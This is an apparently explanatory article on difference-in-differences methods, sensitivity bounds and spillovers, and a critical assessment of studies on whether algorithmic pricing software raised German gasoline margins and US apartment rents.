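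The results are less reassuring for research on firms. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) applied the same procedure to papers in *Management Science* and *Marketing Science*. The estimated effect changed sign in 25.1% of comparisons with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and in 18.0% with imputation. These comparisons cover only about 30 papers, so a few papers have a large influence on the percentages. Disagreement was most common where every unit was eventually treated and where units entered or left the data. Studies of online sellers are likely to have both features, because adoption spreads quickly and shops often open and close.

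Units that already have the software when the data begin, such as any German stations that installed it before 2016, are also a problem. In Hull's sample, a 10-point increase in the share of units treated throughout was associated with a 7.3-point increase in sign changes under Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach.

Calder-Wang and Kim report similar results for the rental data from two-way fixed effects and from Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, which they prefer. This agreement suggests that staggered adoption dates cause little bias in the two-way fixed effects estimates, but it isn't evidence of parallel trends, because both methods assume them.

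### Event studies and sensitivity bounds

Researchers usually present their check of parallel trends as an event-study plot. The horizontal axis shows time relative to adoption, and the vertical axis shows the gap between adopters' and non-adopters' prices, measured relative to the gap in the last period before adoption. If the groups were moving together before adoption, the points for those periods lie near zero. The later points show how the effect develops.

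The older way to draw this plot is a two-way fixed effects regression with a separate coefficient for each period before and after adoption. Roth and colleagues explain that when effects differ between cohorts, the coefficient for one period can pick up effects from other periods. The points before adoption can then slope even when trends are parallel, or look flat when trends are not parallel. Plots built from cohort-by-cohort comparisons avoid this problem.

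Even a correct plot may well fail to reveal a drift large enough to distort the estimated effect. Suppose adopters' prices drift upward by half a cent a year relative to non-adopters', and the study measures this drift with a standard error of half a cent. A test at the 5% level would detect it only 17% of the time. Three years after adoption, the drift would have added 1.5 cents to the gap between the two groups' prices, which could easily be as large as the software's effect.

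Studies that pass the test can be more biased than studies that fail it. When adopters' prices are drifting upward, the plot looks flat mainly in samples where those prices happened to be low just before adoption, which hides the rise. The effect is then measured from that low point, so the estimate includes the chance error as well as the drift.

Instead of a pass or fail, Rambachan and Roth ask how large a violation of parallel trends the finding can survive. Let *δ*ₜ be the gap that would have opened between the two groups by period *t* without the software. Parallel trends means that *δ*ₜ is always zero. One version of their method assumes that, after adoption,

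|*δ*ₜ₊₁ − *δ*ₜ| ≤ *M* × (the largest change in the gap between consecutive periods before adoption).

With *M* = 1, the groups can diverge in any period after adoption by as much as they did in the worst period before it. Suppose that worst change was 0.5 cents, and that the estimated effect is 2 cents in every year after adoption. Leaving aside sampling error, which widens the ranges, the bounds are:

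| Year after adoption | Range of true effects if *M* = 1 | Smallest *M* at which the effect could be zero |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 to 2.5 | 4 |
| Third | 0.5 to 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Fifth | −0.5 to 4.5 | 0.8 |

The range widens over time because the permitted violations add up. An estimate of a given size can therefore be convincing in the first year but not in the fifth. This matters more for the rental data, which cover 15 years, than for the German gasoline data, which cover three.

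Another version suits groups that were already drifting apart steadily. It assumes the drift continues after adoption and limits how much its slope can change from one period to the next. If adopters' prices were rising by 0.3 cents a year relative to non-adopters', a steady drift would account for 0.9 cents of a 2-cent gap in the third year, leaving an effect of 1.1 cents. If the slope could change by up to 0.1 cents each year, the effect would lie between 0.5 and 1.7 cents.

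Under either version, researchers must judge which value of *M* is reasonable by considering what else could have happened when the firm adopted. If stations tend to buy software when a new manager arrives, the manager could cause a jump in prices far larger than anything in the earlier data.

The estimates after adoption in an event-study plot can be hard to interpret, even when trends before adoption match. Calder-Wang and Kim found no difference in those earlier trends for either rents or occupancy. They still estimated the effect for each calendar year rather than relying on the average by time since adoption, which would mix buildings in their second year of adoption during a recession with others in their second year during a boom.

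An event study also doesn't protect against bias from rivals reacting to the software. Rivals have nothing to react to before anyone adopts, so the pre-adoption estimates can be flat even when the estimated effect is badly wrong.

### What happens to the estimate when rivals react

Let *τ*_A be the effect on adopters' prices and *τ*_N the effect on non-adopters' prices, both relative to what the same firms would have charged if nobody in the market had adopted. If the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends,

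difference-in-differences = *τ*_A − *τ*_N.

The usual interpretation assumes that *τ*_N is zero. Suppose two equal sellers both charge $10. One adopts, and its price rises to $10.30 while its rival's rises to $10.80. The difference-in-differences estimate is $0.30 − $0.80 = −$0.50, even though the average price has risen by $0.55. Brown and MacKay's theory of fast and slow sellers predicts this pattern.

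If *s* is the adopters' share of sales, the effect on the market average is

*s*·*τ*_A + (1 − *s*)·*τ*_N = *τ*_N + *s* × difference-in-differences.

In the example this is 0.80 + 0.5 × (−0.50) = 0.55. A comparison within the market gives only the second term. The first, the effect on non-adopters, could be almost anything, as these four cases with equal sellers show:

| Rival's reaction | Change in adopter's price | Change in rival's price | Difference-in-differences | Change in market average |
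|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$1.10 | $0 | +$1.10 | +$0.55 |
| Follows partway | +$0.80 | +$0.30 | +$0.50 | +$0.55 |
| Matches | +$0.55 | +$0.55 | $0 | +$0.55 |
| Raises its price more | +$0.30 | +$0.80 | −$0.50 | +$0.55 |

The effect on the average buyer is the same in all four cases, but the estimate ranges from −$0.50 to +$1.10. An estimate of zero from a comparison with neighbouring sellers is therefore weak evidence that pricing software is harmless.

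The newer estimators for staggered adoption do not solve this problem. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method treats a rival that has not yet adopted as a valid control because it has no software of its own, but that rival may already have changed its price in response to a neighbour's adoption.

Adopters can also affect one another. In *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, Butts (2021) separates the bias from nearby adopters changing the controls' prices from the bias that arises because adopters' own prices partly reflect adoption by their neighbours. In the gasoline example, the software's effect grew from 1 cent to 4 cents. The software might have learned to price better, or the station across the road might have installed it too. A cohort average cannot distinguish between these explanations, even if it measures the 4 cents correctly. The distinction matters for predicting the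 software's effect at a station that is the only one in its town to adopt.

### Four remedies and what they cost

If sellers react only to others in their town, a researcher can average all prices in each town and compare towns that have an adopter with towns that have none. If prices stay at $10 in the towns without an adopter, the comparison gives the correct $0.55. The average should weight each seller by its sales before adoption, because buyers may move to the cheaper seller afterwards. If the adopter's share rose from 50% to 60%, the average price paid would fall from $10.55 to $10.50, although neither seller had changed its price again.

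This approach needs many separate markets. In the July 2020 draft of the German gasoline study, only about 600 of the two-station ZIP codes had an adopter. The effect is harder to see when few sellers adopt. If adopters make up 10% of a town's sales and raise their prices by 1%, and their rivals don't react, the town's average price rises by only 0.1%. And if drivers regularly cross the boundary between two ZIP codes, stations in the supposedly unaffected one may react too.

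*Comparing markets by penetration.* Researchers can test whether prices rise with the share of sellers in a market that have adopted the software. Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods within the same city, because they considered demand too different between cities. They measured how an adopter's rent and occupancy change as more of the buildings around it use the same software. Coordinated pricing is easier to detect this way than by comparing adopters with non-adopters next door. But because they looked only at adopters, their estimates do not include *τ*_N or the effect on the whole market.

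Software may also spread fastest in neighbourhoods where rents would have risen anyway. Occupancy data help rule out stronger demand as the cause, since it should fill buildings as well as raise rents. Higher costs are harder to rule out, because a landlord whose costs rise may charge more and accept more vacancies, just as a coordinating landlord would. Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that these comparisons cannot separate higher costs from coordination without further assumptions about costs.

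The comparison can also mislead when markets respond differently to the software. Suppose penetration rises from zero to 40% in one town and raises prices by 1 cent, while in another town it rises from zero to 20% and raises prices by 1.5 cents. Subtracting the second town's increase from the first's gives −0.5 cents, so more software appears to lower prices even though it raised them in both towns. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) shows that this reversal can happen even when all units start treatment at the same time. Interpreting the difference as the effect of more penetration requires assuming that, at 40% penetration, the second town would have had the same price increase as the first.

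*Use distant controls.* A researcher can compare an adopter with sellers too far away to compete with it. Nearby non-adopters then form a separate group, and their price changes relative to the distant sellers measure the spillover. One way to do this is to estimate

*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *τ*·*D*ᵢₜ + *γ*·(1 − *D*ᵢₜ)·*Near*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ,

where *Near*ᵢₜ is 1 if there is an adopter within, say, two kilometres. In the two-seller example with a stable distant price, *τ* is 0.30 and *γ* is 0.80. Butts proposes methods along these lines and extends them to staggered adoption. This matters because the simple regression above would still use old adopters as controls for new ones.

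Distant sellers, however, may face different costs and customers. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) points out that researchers choose neighbours as controls because they resemble the treated units, yet neighbours are also the most exposed to spillovers. In the example, the neighbour's reaction lowers the estimated effect on the adopter by $0.80. If distant prices would have grown by $0.20 more or less than local ones, the estimate would be $0.10 or $0.50 instead of the true $0.30. This $0.20 error is large relative to the effect, but it is a quarter of the error from using the neighbour.

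Sometimes no unaffected seller exists. A chain that charges one price nationwide may respond to an adopter in Munich by also raising its price in Hamburg. Online, every shop that ships the same humidifier may compete with the adopter. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) discusses this problem for synthetic controls, which are weighted mixtures of untreated units chosen to track the treated unit before the change. Most of the untreated units may be affected, and a good match may be impossible without them. The paper's method keeps them and models the spillovers, so the result depends on modelling their pattern correctly.

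The cleanest design would be an experiment that varies the share of sellers who adopt. A software vendor or an online marketplace could randomly assign some markets to have no adopters, others to have half, and others to have only adopters, and then choose the adopters at random within each market. Prices in the markets with no adopters would be the baseline. Comparing non-adopters in the half-adopted markets with that baseline would give *τ*_N, and comparing adopters in those markets with it would give *τ*_A.

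The markets with full adoption are necessary because the effect may not grow in proportion to the share of sellers that adopt. In the two-seller example, adoption by one seller raised the average price by $0.55, but adoption by both may not raise it by $1.10. If prices rose because one seller could react faster than the other, they might fall back towards $10 once both react equally fast. If the two programs coordinate, prices could rise by much more than $1.10.

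Such an experiment requires the vendor's cooperation and many markets, because it randomises whole markets. It may have to run for months if the software learns slowly. Landlords might refuse to join a trial that could produce evidence of coordinated rents. Comparisons between markets would also miss any effect common to all of them, such as a change in interest rates prompted by higher inflation.

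### A checklist for judging a study

1. *Which firms are the controls in each period?* If some already have the software, look for an estimate that excludes them. This is especially important when few firms never adopt.
2. *What does the headline number average over?* An average over all adopters and years can differ a lot from the effect today.
3. *How large a difference in trends could the study have missed?* A flat plot with wide error bars is weak evidence. A stated value of *M* at which the finding disappears is more informative.
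4. *Do the controls compete with the adopters?* If so, the estimate is the effect on adopters minus the effect on rivals, and even its sign may be misleading for the market.
5. *Does the study report prices for adopters and non-adopters separately, relative to an unaffected market?* Without both changes and the sellers' shares of sales, nobody can calculate the effect on the average buyer.
6. *If it compares markets by penetration, why did some have more software?* Data on quantities can help to rule out stronger demand, but ruling out higher costs takes separate evidence.
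7. *Does the conclusion stay within the range of penetration in the data?* Markets where a fifth of sellers use the software may say little about markets where all of them do.

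## Judging the evidence from gasoline stations

The main evidence that pricing software raises gasoline prices is the German study by Clark, Ershov and their co-authors. In the version published in 2024, they found that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with competitors, and that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the software weakens competition. But the result depends almost entirely on the instrumental variable they used, and the size of the effect has changed considerably between versions.

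### The study and its results

The researchers used prices from about 16,000 stations between January 2016 and December 2018, which includes the software's arrival in 2017. They averaged each station's working-day prices between 7 am and 9 pm, then subtracted taxes and the wholesale price at the nearest of eight refinery and storage areas to get its margin. In the January 2021 draft, the average station charged €1.36 for a litre of E5, the most common gasoline, and earned a margin of 8.3 cents.

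They compared monthly margins in a two-way fixed effects regression. As an instrument for a station's adoption of algorithmic pricing, they used the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, a stand-in for support from headquarters. If that share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was 6.5 percentage points more likely to have adopted.

In their 2023 summary, Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15%, with a much stronger effect where stations had competitors. Margins rose by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. The January 2021 draft by Clark and Ershov and their co-authors found a smaller average effect. It gives the results in cents, with standard errors that imply these 95% ranges:

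| Who adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters alone in their ZIP code | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopters with other stations in their ZIP code | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One of two stations in a ZIP code (average of both) | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both stations in a ZIP code | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The largest effect, 3.2 cents, comes from few places. Of nearly 1,300 ZIP codes with two stations, only about 100 had two adopters.

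These ranges probably understate the uncertainty. The researchers calculated the standard errors as if each ZIP code were independent, but the instrument varies by brand, and the five largest brands have 43% of the stations. A change at one of their headquarters could move margins in hundreds of ZIP codes at once.

### How the estimate changed between versions

| Version | Main choices | Effect of adoption | Effect where all stations adopted |
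|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | E10 fuel, margin over crude oil | 1.5 cents, 12% | 3.4 cents, nearly 30% |
| December 2020 and January 2021 | E5 fuel, margin over wholesale price | 0.8 cents, 9% | 3.2 cents, 38% |
| 2023 summary | New adoption markers, three-station markets added | about 15% | almost 40% |

Other versions give different figures. In a 2020 working paper, Assad reports 9% and 28%. A Marketing Science Institute notice for a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives 30% for two- and three-station markets where all stations adopted pricing algorithms.

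The percentages are hard to compare because the base changed from the margin over crude oil, which includes the cost of refining and averaged about 13 cents, to the margin over the wholesale price, which averaged 8.3 cents. The average effect therefore fell by almost half in cents, from 1.5 to 0.8, but only from 12% to 9% of the margin. Where both stations adopted, the effect fell slightly in cents but rose as a percentage. If the average margin stayed near 8.3 cents in the later work, 15% would be about 1.2 cents.

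The new measure of cost cannot explain why the estimated effect on prices shrank from 1.5 cents in July 2020 to 0.6 cents in the January 2021 draft. The 0.6 cents is the estimated change in the pump price. The 1.5 cents is, in practice, an estimate of the same thing, because all stations face the same crude oil price on a given day and the regression's monthly constants already remove it.

Part of the drop may come from the control the researchers added for how many of a station's competitors had adopted the software. If the software raises margins mainly when competitors use it too, this control removes some of the effect. The researchers also changed the fuel they studied and used a stricter rule for identifying adopters, but they report similar results when they vary either one.

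### What a driver pays

Gasoline margins are thin, so a large percentage change in the margin is a small change in the price. In the July 2020 draft by Clark, Ershov and their co-authors, the average litre of E10 cost €1.34, so the increase of 1.5 cents was about 1.1%. In the January 2021 draft, the increase was 0.6 cents, or 0.4% of the €1.36 price of E5. Where both stations in a ZIP code adopted algorithmic pricing, prices rose by 4 cents, or 3%. On a 50-litre tank, these three increases come to 75 cents, 30 cents and €2.

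A 15% rise in margins from a base of 8.3 cents would raise the pump price by about 1.5 cents, or again about 1%, including Germany's 19% value-added tax.

These figures describe posted prices, which can differ from what drivers pay on average. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, found that on weekdays in February 2026 the average German E5 price fell from 187.9 cents at 7 am to 178.1 cents at 7 pm. This daily swing is several times the estimated effect of the software, so the average price drivers pay depends heavily on when they buy.

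The researchers had no data on sales and gave every hour between 7 am and 9 pm equal weight. Suppose the software adds 4 cents during a quarter of those hours, when stations sell a tenth of their fuel, and leaves prices in the other hours unchanged. The average posted price would rise by 1 cent, but the average price paid would rise by 0.4 cents.

### Could brands have raised margins some other way?

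Without the instrument, the July 2020 draft found that adopters' margins fell by 0.1 cents. Where both stations in a ZIP code adopted, the estimate was an increase of 0.1 cents, too small to distinguish from zero. With the instrument, the estimates were increases of 1.5 cents for adopters and 3.4 cents where both stations adopted.

The researchers attribute the difference to the kinds of stations that adopted. This would explain the whole gap only if, without the software, adopters' margins would have fallen by about 1.6 cents relative to non-adopters'. That could have happened if, for example, stations bought the software when a new competitor was about to reduce their margins. Adopters were in denser areas with more competition, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the instrument may measure the effect at stations that adopt only with their brand's support, and these stations may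 gain more than other adopters.

A less favourable explanation is that brands with many adopters also raised margins in other ways, and a small increase would be enough. Suppose 35% of one brand's stations have adopted and 15% of another's. The instrument then predicts that a station of the first brand is 13 percentage points more likely to adopt than one of the second. With an effect of 0.8 cents per adopter, the two brands' average margins would differ by only 0.1 cents. Any unrelated policy that raised the first brand's margins by that much would produce the whole estimate.

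The instrument also relies on the same inferred adoption dates as the rest of the study. If a brand's headquarters told its stations to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals without using the software, the researchers would count many of those stations as adopters and the brand as a supporter of the software.

Once the researchers account for a brand's size, its share of adopters is unrelated to local population or to the number of competitors its stations face. When they replace a station's own brand with another brand, the instrument shows no effect. The results also hold when they drop Aral's stations, the markets where Shell operates, or all data from 2016. These checks make it unlikely that an industry-wide change or one of the two largest brands explains the results, but they cannot rule out that several brands changed other policies when they began to support the software.

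Broadband quality is a more useful check because it does not depend on what brands do. Using it as the instrument gives similar but somewhat larger estimates. But faster internet may have reached growing areas first, where margins could have risen anyway. The researchers also could not use it for ZIP codes with two stations, because the internet data cover larger areas, so the estimate of 3.2 cents depends on the brand instrument alone.

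Dated contracts between brands and software vendors would be better evidence than inferred shares. Some could be available, since the vendor Kalibrate has had contracts with the brands Orlen and HEM in Germany.

### Stations without competitors

Better forecasts of demand or cost should help any station, while weaker competition can help only a station that has competitors. The researchers therefore compared adopters that were alone in their ZIP code with adopters that were not. Margins rose by 0.3 cents for the stations that were alone and by 0.9 cents for the others.

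Only the second increase is statistically significant, but the two may not differ. The gap between them is 0.6 cents, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the estimates are independent, so stations without competitors could easily have gained as much as the others.

ZIP codes are also a rough way to identify local monopolies. About 94% of all stations had another station within 5 kilometres, so about 1,000 did not. Yet the researchers counted 2,094 stations as monopolists, so more than half of these must have had another station within 5 kilometres, sometimes just across a ZIP code boundary. Counting those stations as monopolists makes the monopolist and non-monopolist groups more alike and could hide a real difference between them.

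When the July 2020 draft instead defined monopolists as stations with no rival within 1 kilometre, their margins did rise after adoption, by a little over half as much as margins at other stations. The researchers attribute this to many of these stations having a competitor slightly farther away.

The groups differ in other ways too. A station that is alone in its ZIP code is more likely to be rural and to have fewer customers for the software to learn from, which could by itself explain a smaller gain. The software seems to have done something useful at such stations, since their highest prices fell by 1.2 cents. This fits responsive pricing, in which the software avoids prices that are too high for the day's demand.

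The comparison within two-station ZIP codes is stronger evidence. Margins were 4 cents higher where both stations had adopted than where only one had, and this gap is about twice its standard error even under the least favourable assumption about how the two estimates are related. The comparison is also evidence against Brown and MacKay's theory that one fast seller can raise prices on its own, since non-adopters showed no significant change when the station next door adopted. But the range for markets with one adopter is wide enough that an average increase of half a cent could have gone unnoticed.

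### Why margins took a year to rise

In the July 2020 draft, margins did not change significantly during the first year after both stations in a ZIP code had adopted algorithmic pricing. They then rose to a peak of 3.2 cents above the baseline after 20 months. The January 2021 draft puts the increase at 0.6 cents for the first six months, 1.2 cents for the next six and 3.9 cents after that. The last figure has a 95% range of 0.4 to 7.4 cents, so a steady increase from the start fits the data about as well as a sudden one after a year.

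In their December 2020 draft, Clark, Ershov and their co-authors interpret the delay before margins rose as a sign of learning. They reason that programs too crude to compete properly would raise margins immediately, whereas programs that learn to avoid competition would need time. They cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which profits barely changed for the first 500,000 periods, and note that this would take at least a year if each period lasted a few minutes.

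The match in timing is weak evidence because it depends on what counts as a period. If a period is one minute, 500,000 periods take about a year, which is roughly the right delay. But stations changed their prices about nine times a day after a break in their repricing. If the software learned only from its own price changes, 500,000 periods would take about 150 years. Training on historical data would shorten this by an unknown amount.

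The researchers also don't know whether the German software could learn to collude. The vendor a2i, which told them it was never active in Germany, has published a description of its program. A neural network predicts the results of different prices, and the program then picks a price to suit the station's goals. The description includes nothing about trying prices that lose money at first, which is how the simulated programs learned to collude. The researchers argue that such a program could still reduce competition if it plans a sequence of prices, because Germany's public price data would let it detect a rival's price cut almost immediately.

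Other events in 2018 could explain the apparent delay in the effect of adoption. Most inferred adoptions date from mid-2017, so "a year after adoption" mostly means the second half of 2018. The monthly constants remove changes that affected all of Germany equally, but not regional ones, such as the disruption to fuel deliveries in the west and south when the Rhine ran low that autumn. A brand that changed its pricing policy in 2018 could also produce an apparent delay. So could further adoption just outside the ZIP code, which would be an effect of the software but not of learning.

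Comparing early and late adopters could help to separate these explanations. If the software needs a year to learn, margins should rise in early 2018 in ZIP codes where both stations had adopted it by early 2017, and in late 2018 in those where both had not adopted it until late 2017. If an event in 2018 was responsible, margins should rise at the same time in both groups. The two groups together contain only about 100 ZIP codes, so the comparison might not give a clear answer.

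### Matching a rival's price cuts

When two competing stations had both adopted pricing algorithms, the probability that one followed the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. The increase was 6 points in the first six months and 23 points after a year. Stations did not become more likely to follow a price increase.

A price cut is less profitable when rivals match it quickly. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents, earning €8 an hour. One cuts its price by 1 cent and attracts another 50 litres an hour, which raises its hourly profit to €10.50. Once the rival matches the cut, both earn €7 an hour. If the rival takes an hour to match, the first station gains €2.50, then loses it over the next two and a half hours at the lower price. If the rival takes five minutes, the gain is 21 cents and disappears within 13 minutes.

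Undercutting became rarer. In ZIP codes without adopters, the usually more expensive station had the lower price on about 10% of days. The estimated drop after both stations adopted pricing algorithms is 13 percentage points, rising to 21 points after a year. A share of 10% cannot fall that far, so the estimates are too imprecise to show more than the direction of the change.

The researchers used response time to identify adopters, so the stations they identified were bound to show some increase in fast responses. The difference between responses to price cuts and to price increases is more informative, because the marker covered both. But software can match cuts without learning. In 2015, Shell guaranteed loyalty-card customers the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, updated within 30 minutes. Dewenter and Schwalbe (2016) and Cabral and colleagues (2018) found that this fixed rule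 quickly raised average prices. Software that matched every cut might also raise them.

### Evidence from outside the study

*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, rated the 2020 draft "weak positive" evidence. The later versions improved the adoption markers and added markets with three stations, but kept the brand instrument. Re-estimating the effect with newer methods for staggered adoption would not settle the matter, because most of them compare adopters and non-adopters without an instrument. In the drafts, that comparison shows no increase in margins.

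All the stations in the study are in Germany, though people sometimes describe it as cross-country. The results may not carry over to countries without a public price database, where software has less data to train on and is slower to detect a rival's price cut. Denmark would be a natural place for a second study because the fuel company OK Benzin is known to have bought a2i's software there in 2011.

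Since 1 April 2026, German stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but they can cut them at any time. Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, compared Berlin prices in the two weeks before and after the change. The average price was higher afterward at every hour of the day, although crude oil was about 1 cent cheaper. The study had no comparison group, and the Iran war had unsettled fuel markets in March, so the increase may have had other causes.

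Denter also models a station that sets a high price at noon because it cannot raise the price later in the day. The average posted price rises only if strong demand later in the day is likely and would far exceed weak demand. In that case, the noon price is so high that the station sells nothing while demand is weak, which seems unlikely for a real station. Otherwise the average price stays the same and consumers benefit.

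Austria has had a similar rule since 2011. Siemroth cites a study by Becker and colleagues (2021) that found a substantial short-run fall in prices, and later work suggesting that part of the benefit may have faded. In Germany, Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's first evaluation found steadier prices over the day, but probably not lower ones. The hoped-for price cuts had still not come by September 2026, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the Federal Cartel Office has also recorded many deviations from the rule.

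None of this measures the effect of pricing software, but researchers could use the rule to help measure it. A station can still match a rival's cut, but starting a price war is more costly because neither station can raise its price again until the next noon. If the software keeps margins high by matching cuts, the rule should not lower margins where both stations use it, and might raise them. If the software instead earns its margin by raising prices several times a day as demand changes, adopters' margins should fall more than non-adopters'. Researchers would need to identify adopters from data before April 2026, because the rule changed how often stations across the country reprice.

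## Judging the evidence from apartment rents

Unlike the German gasoline researchers, Calder-Wang and Kim have data on quantities as well as prices, because they know how full each apartment building was. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they conclude that the software makes rents follow demand more closely. They also conclude that landlords using the same product set rents much as a single owner would, and that this added about $25 a month to the rent of each of their apartments in 2019.

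The evidence that adopters charged more during the recovery is good, but the evidence for coordination is weaker because it depends on assumptions about landlords' costs that nobody has checked against their accounts.

### Rents through the recession and the recovery

These are Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates for selected years, first with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and then with an instrument for adoption. An asterisk marks an estimate that differs from zero at the 5% level:

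| Year | Rent | Occupancy, in points | Rent, with instrument | Occupancy, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.9% | +0.3 | −2.0% | −1.7 |
| 2009 | −3.7%* | +0.4 | −15.9%* | −0.5 |
| 2010 | −0.7% | −0.2 | −7.0%* | −0.7 |
| 2012 | +0.7% | −0.5* | −2.3%* | −1.1* |
| 2015 | +2.7%* | −0.7* | +3.7%* | −1.0* |
| 2018 | +2.0%* | −0.5 | +4.4%* | −0.4 |

At the sample's average rent of $1,374, adopters charged about $51 less in 2009 and $37 more in 2015 than they otherwise would have. The 2015 fall in occupancy amounts to one or two more empty apartments in an average building of 194. Despite those vacancies, adopters' revenue was about 1.9% higher.

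These are asking rents, so adopters could have advertised high rents and given new tenants a free month. They did so only slightly more often than non-adopters, and the difference is worth about 0.05% of a year's rent.

In a recession, responsive pricing should lower rents and raise occupancy, while coordination should do the opposite. Calder-Wang and Kim consider their evidence for responsive pricing strong, but it rests mostly on rents in a single year, 2009, when only about 1,900 buildings had the software. With their preferred method, the gains in occupancy are too small to distinguish from zero, though a two-way fixed effects regression shows a significant gain of 0.3 points in 2009. The estimates that use the instrument show, if anything, lower occupancy among adopters in all three recession years. Lower rents combined with lower occupancy would suggest weaker demand for those buildings.

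That could have happened, because adopters' buildings are newer and attract younger tenants with higher incomes, who may have been quicker to move in with friends or family when jobs disappeared. Adopters' rents did fall further relative to non-adopters' in cities where unemployment rose more, but either responsive pricing or tenants who are more sensitive to the economy would explain this.

The instrument is how common the software was in a management company's other cities. It predicts adoption well. If the software's share in those cities is 10 percentage points higher, the company's buildings are about 19 points more likely to have it. But the instrument has a related weakness. The software was most common in fast-growing cities such as Raleigh, Seattle, Charlotte and Austin, and least common in Milwaukee, Cincinnati and New Orleans, so the instrument also separates companies that expanded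 in booming cities from those that did not. If the expanding companies were short of cash in 2009 and cut rents everywhere to fill their buildings, those cuts would be counted as an effect of the software. It is hard to believe that software alone lowered rents by 16%.

A single average would be misleading. Adopters' rents were 0.6% higher if each year from 2006 to 2018 counts equally, but about 1.4% higher if each year is weighted by its number of adopters, because most adopters joined after the recession. A study that ended in 2010 would have found that the software lowered rents by about 1%. None of these averages can be used to predict the effect in the next recession.

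The non-adopters also compete with the adopters for tenants, so if they raised their rents in response, the estimates for the recovery are too low.

### Rents where neighbours use the same software

In Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison by penetration, these are the effects on an adopter of a 10-point increase in the share of apartments in its census tract that use the same product:

| Product | Rent | Occupancy, in points |
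|---|---|---|
| YieldStar (RealPage) | +0.4% | −0.40 |
| Lease Rent Options (LRO) | +0.7% | −0.56 |

Responsive pricing alone cannot produce higher rents and lower occupancy together. In a slump, non-adopters' outdated rents are too high, so some of their tenants move to adopters. As more landlords adopt, each adopter gains fewer of these tenants, and adopters' rents and occupancy both fall. In a boom, non-adopters' rents are too low and draw tenants away from adopters. As more landlords adopt, there are fewer underpriced apartments, and adopters' rents and occupancy both rise. Calder-Wang and Kim found that adopters' rents and occupancy moved in opposite directions in nearly every year, as one would expect if landlords coordinate.

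A rise in costs could produce the same pattern, for example if insurance premiums went up most in neighbourhoods with many new buildings, where the software is also common. The regression removes cost changes shared by all similar buildings in a city, but not those specific to a neighbourhood.

New construction could also explain why rents and vacancies rise together. Developers build in popular neighbourhoods, and a new tower can take a year or more to fill and draw tenants from nearby buildings. Vacancies may therefore increase while rents keep rising, even though strong demand normally fills buildings.

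The result for YieldStar is also less robust than the one for LRO. When Calder-Wang and Kim compare tracts within the same submarket, a part of a city with its own rental conditions, the effect of a 10-point increase on YieldStar rents falls to 0.2% and is no longer significant. The effect on LRO rents falls to 0.4% but remains significant. The weaker result for YieldStar fits poorly with the theory that landlords coordinate by pooling private data, because YieldStar needed more of competitors' private data than LRO did, according to the Justice Department's complaint against RealPage.

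The figures also imply almost no gain in revenue. For YieldStar, a 0.4% higher rent and a 0.4-point fall in occupancy roughly cancel out. Landlords who set rents jointly should make more profit as their group grows, but with revenue nearly flat, they would do so only if an occupied apartment costs noticeably more to run than an empty one.

### How the conduct test works

To separate coordination from costs, Calder-Wang and Kim used a conduct test, which compares how well competition and coordination explain observed prices and quantities. They ran it on ten cities, including Seattle, Dallas and Los Angeles, with data from 2009 to 2019:

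1. *Estimate demand.* The model gives the probability that household *i* rents apartment type *j* as exp(*v*ᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(*v*ᵢₖ)), where *v*ᵢⱼ depends on the rent, the apartment's features and the household's income, age and size. The 1 stands for rentals outside the database.
2. *Calculate two markups for each building.* One maximises the building owner's own profit, and the other maximises the combined profit of all landlords using the same software.
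3. *Subtract each markup from the actual rent.* This gives two estimates of the building's marginal cost, one for each theory.
4. *Remove the part of the cost that the building and its occupancy explain.* Marginal cost rises steeply as a building fills up.
5. *Check whether the remaining cost is related to the instruments.* These measure how many similar buildings are nearby. They should affect the markup but not the cost, so under the right theory there should be no relationship.

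The difference between the two markups comes from tenants who move between buildings in the same group. With two identical buildings,

joint markup = separate markup / (1 − *D*),

where *D* is the share of tenants leaving one building who move to the other. In the demand estimates, a building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its tenants. The markup that maximises its own profit is the rent divided by that elasticity, or about $550 on the 2019 average rent of $1,798. If 4.5% of departing tenants moved to a building with the same software, the joint markup would be about $576, or $26 more. The gain is small because most tenants who leave go somewhere else entirely.

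To see how the last step works, suppose two buildings each cost $1,000 a month per apartment to run, and each would charge $1,450 if it maximised only its own profit. One of them coordinates with a similar building across the street that uses the same software, so it charges $1,500. A researcher who assumes separate pricing subtracts $450 from both rents and concludes that costs are $1,050 and $1,000. If costs appear higher wherever a similar building with the same software is nearby, separate pricing is probably the wrong assumption. Costs could really be higher there, but the test assumes they are not.

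### What the test found

A statistic above 1.96 favours joint profit maximisation, and one below −1.96 favours separate profit maximisation:

| Landlords compared | Period | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Users of LRO | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| Users of RealPage's own software | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
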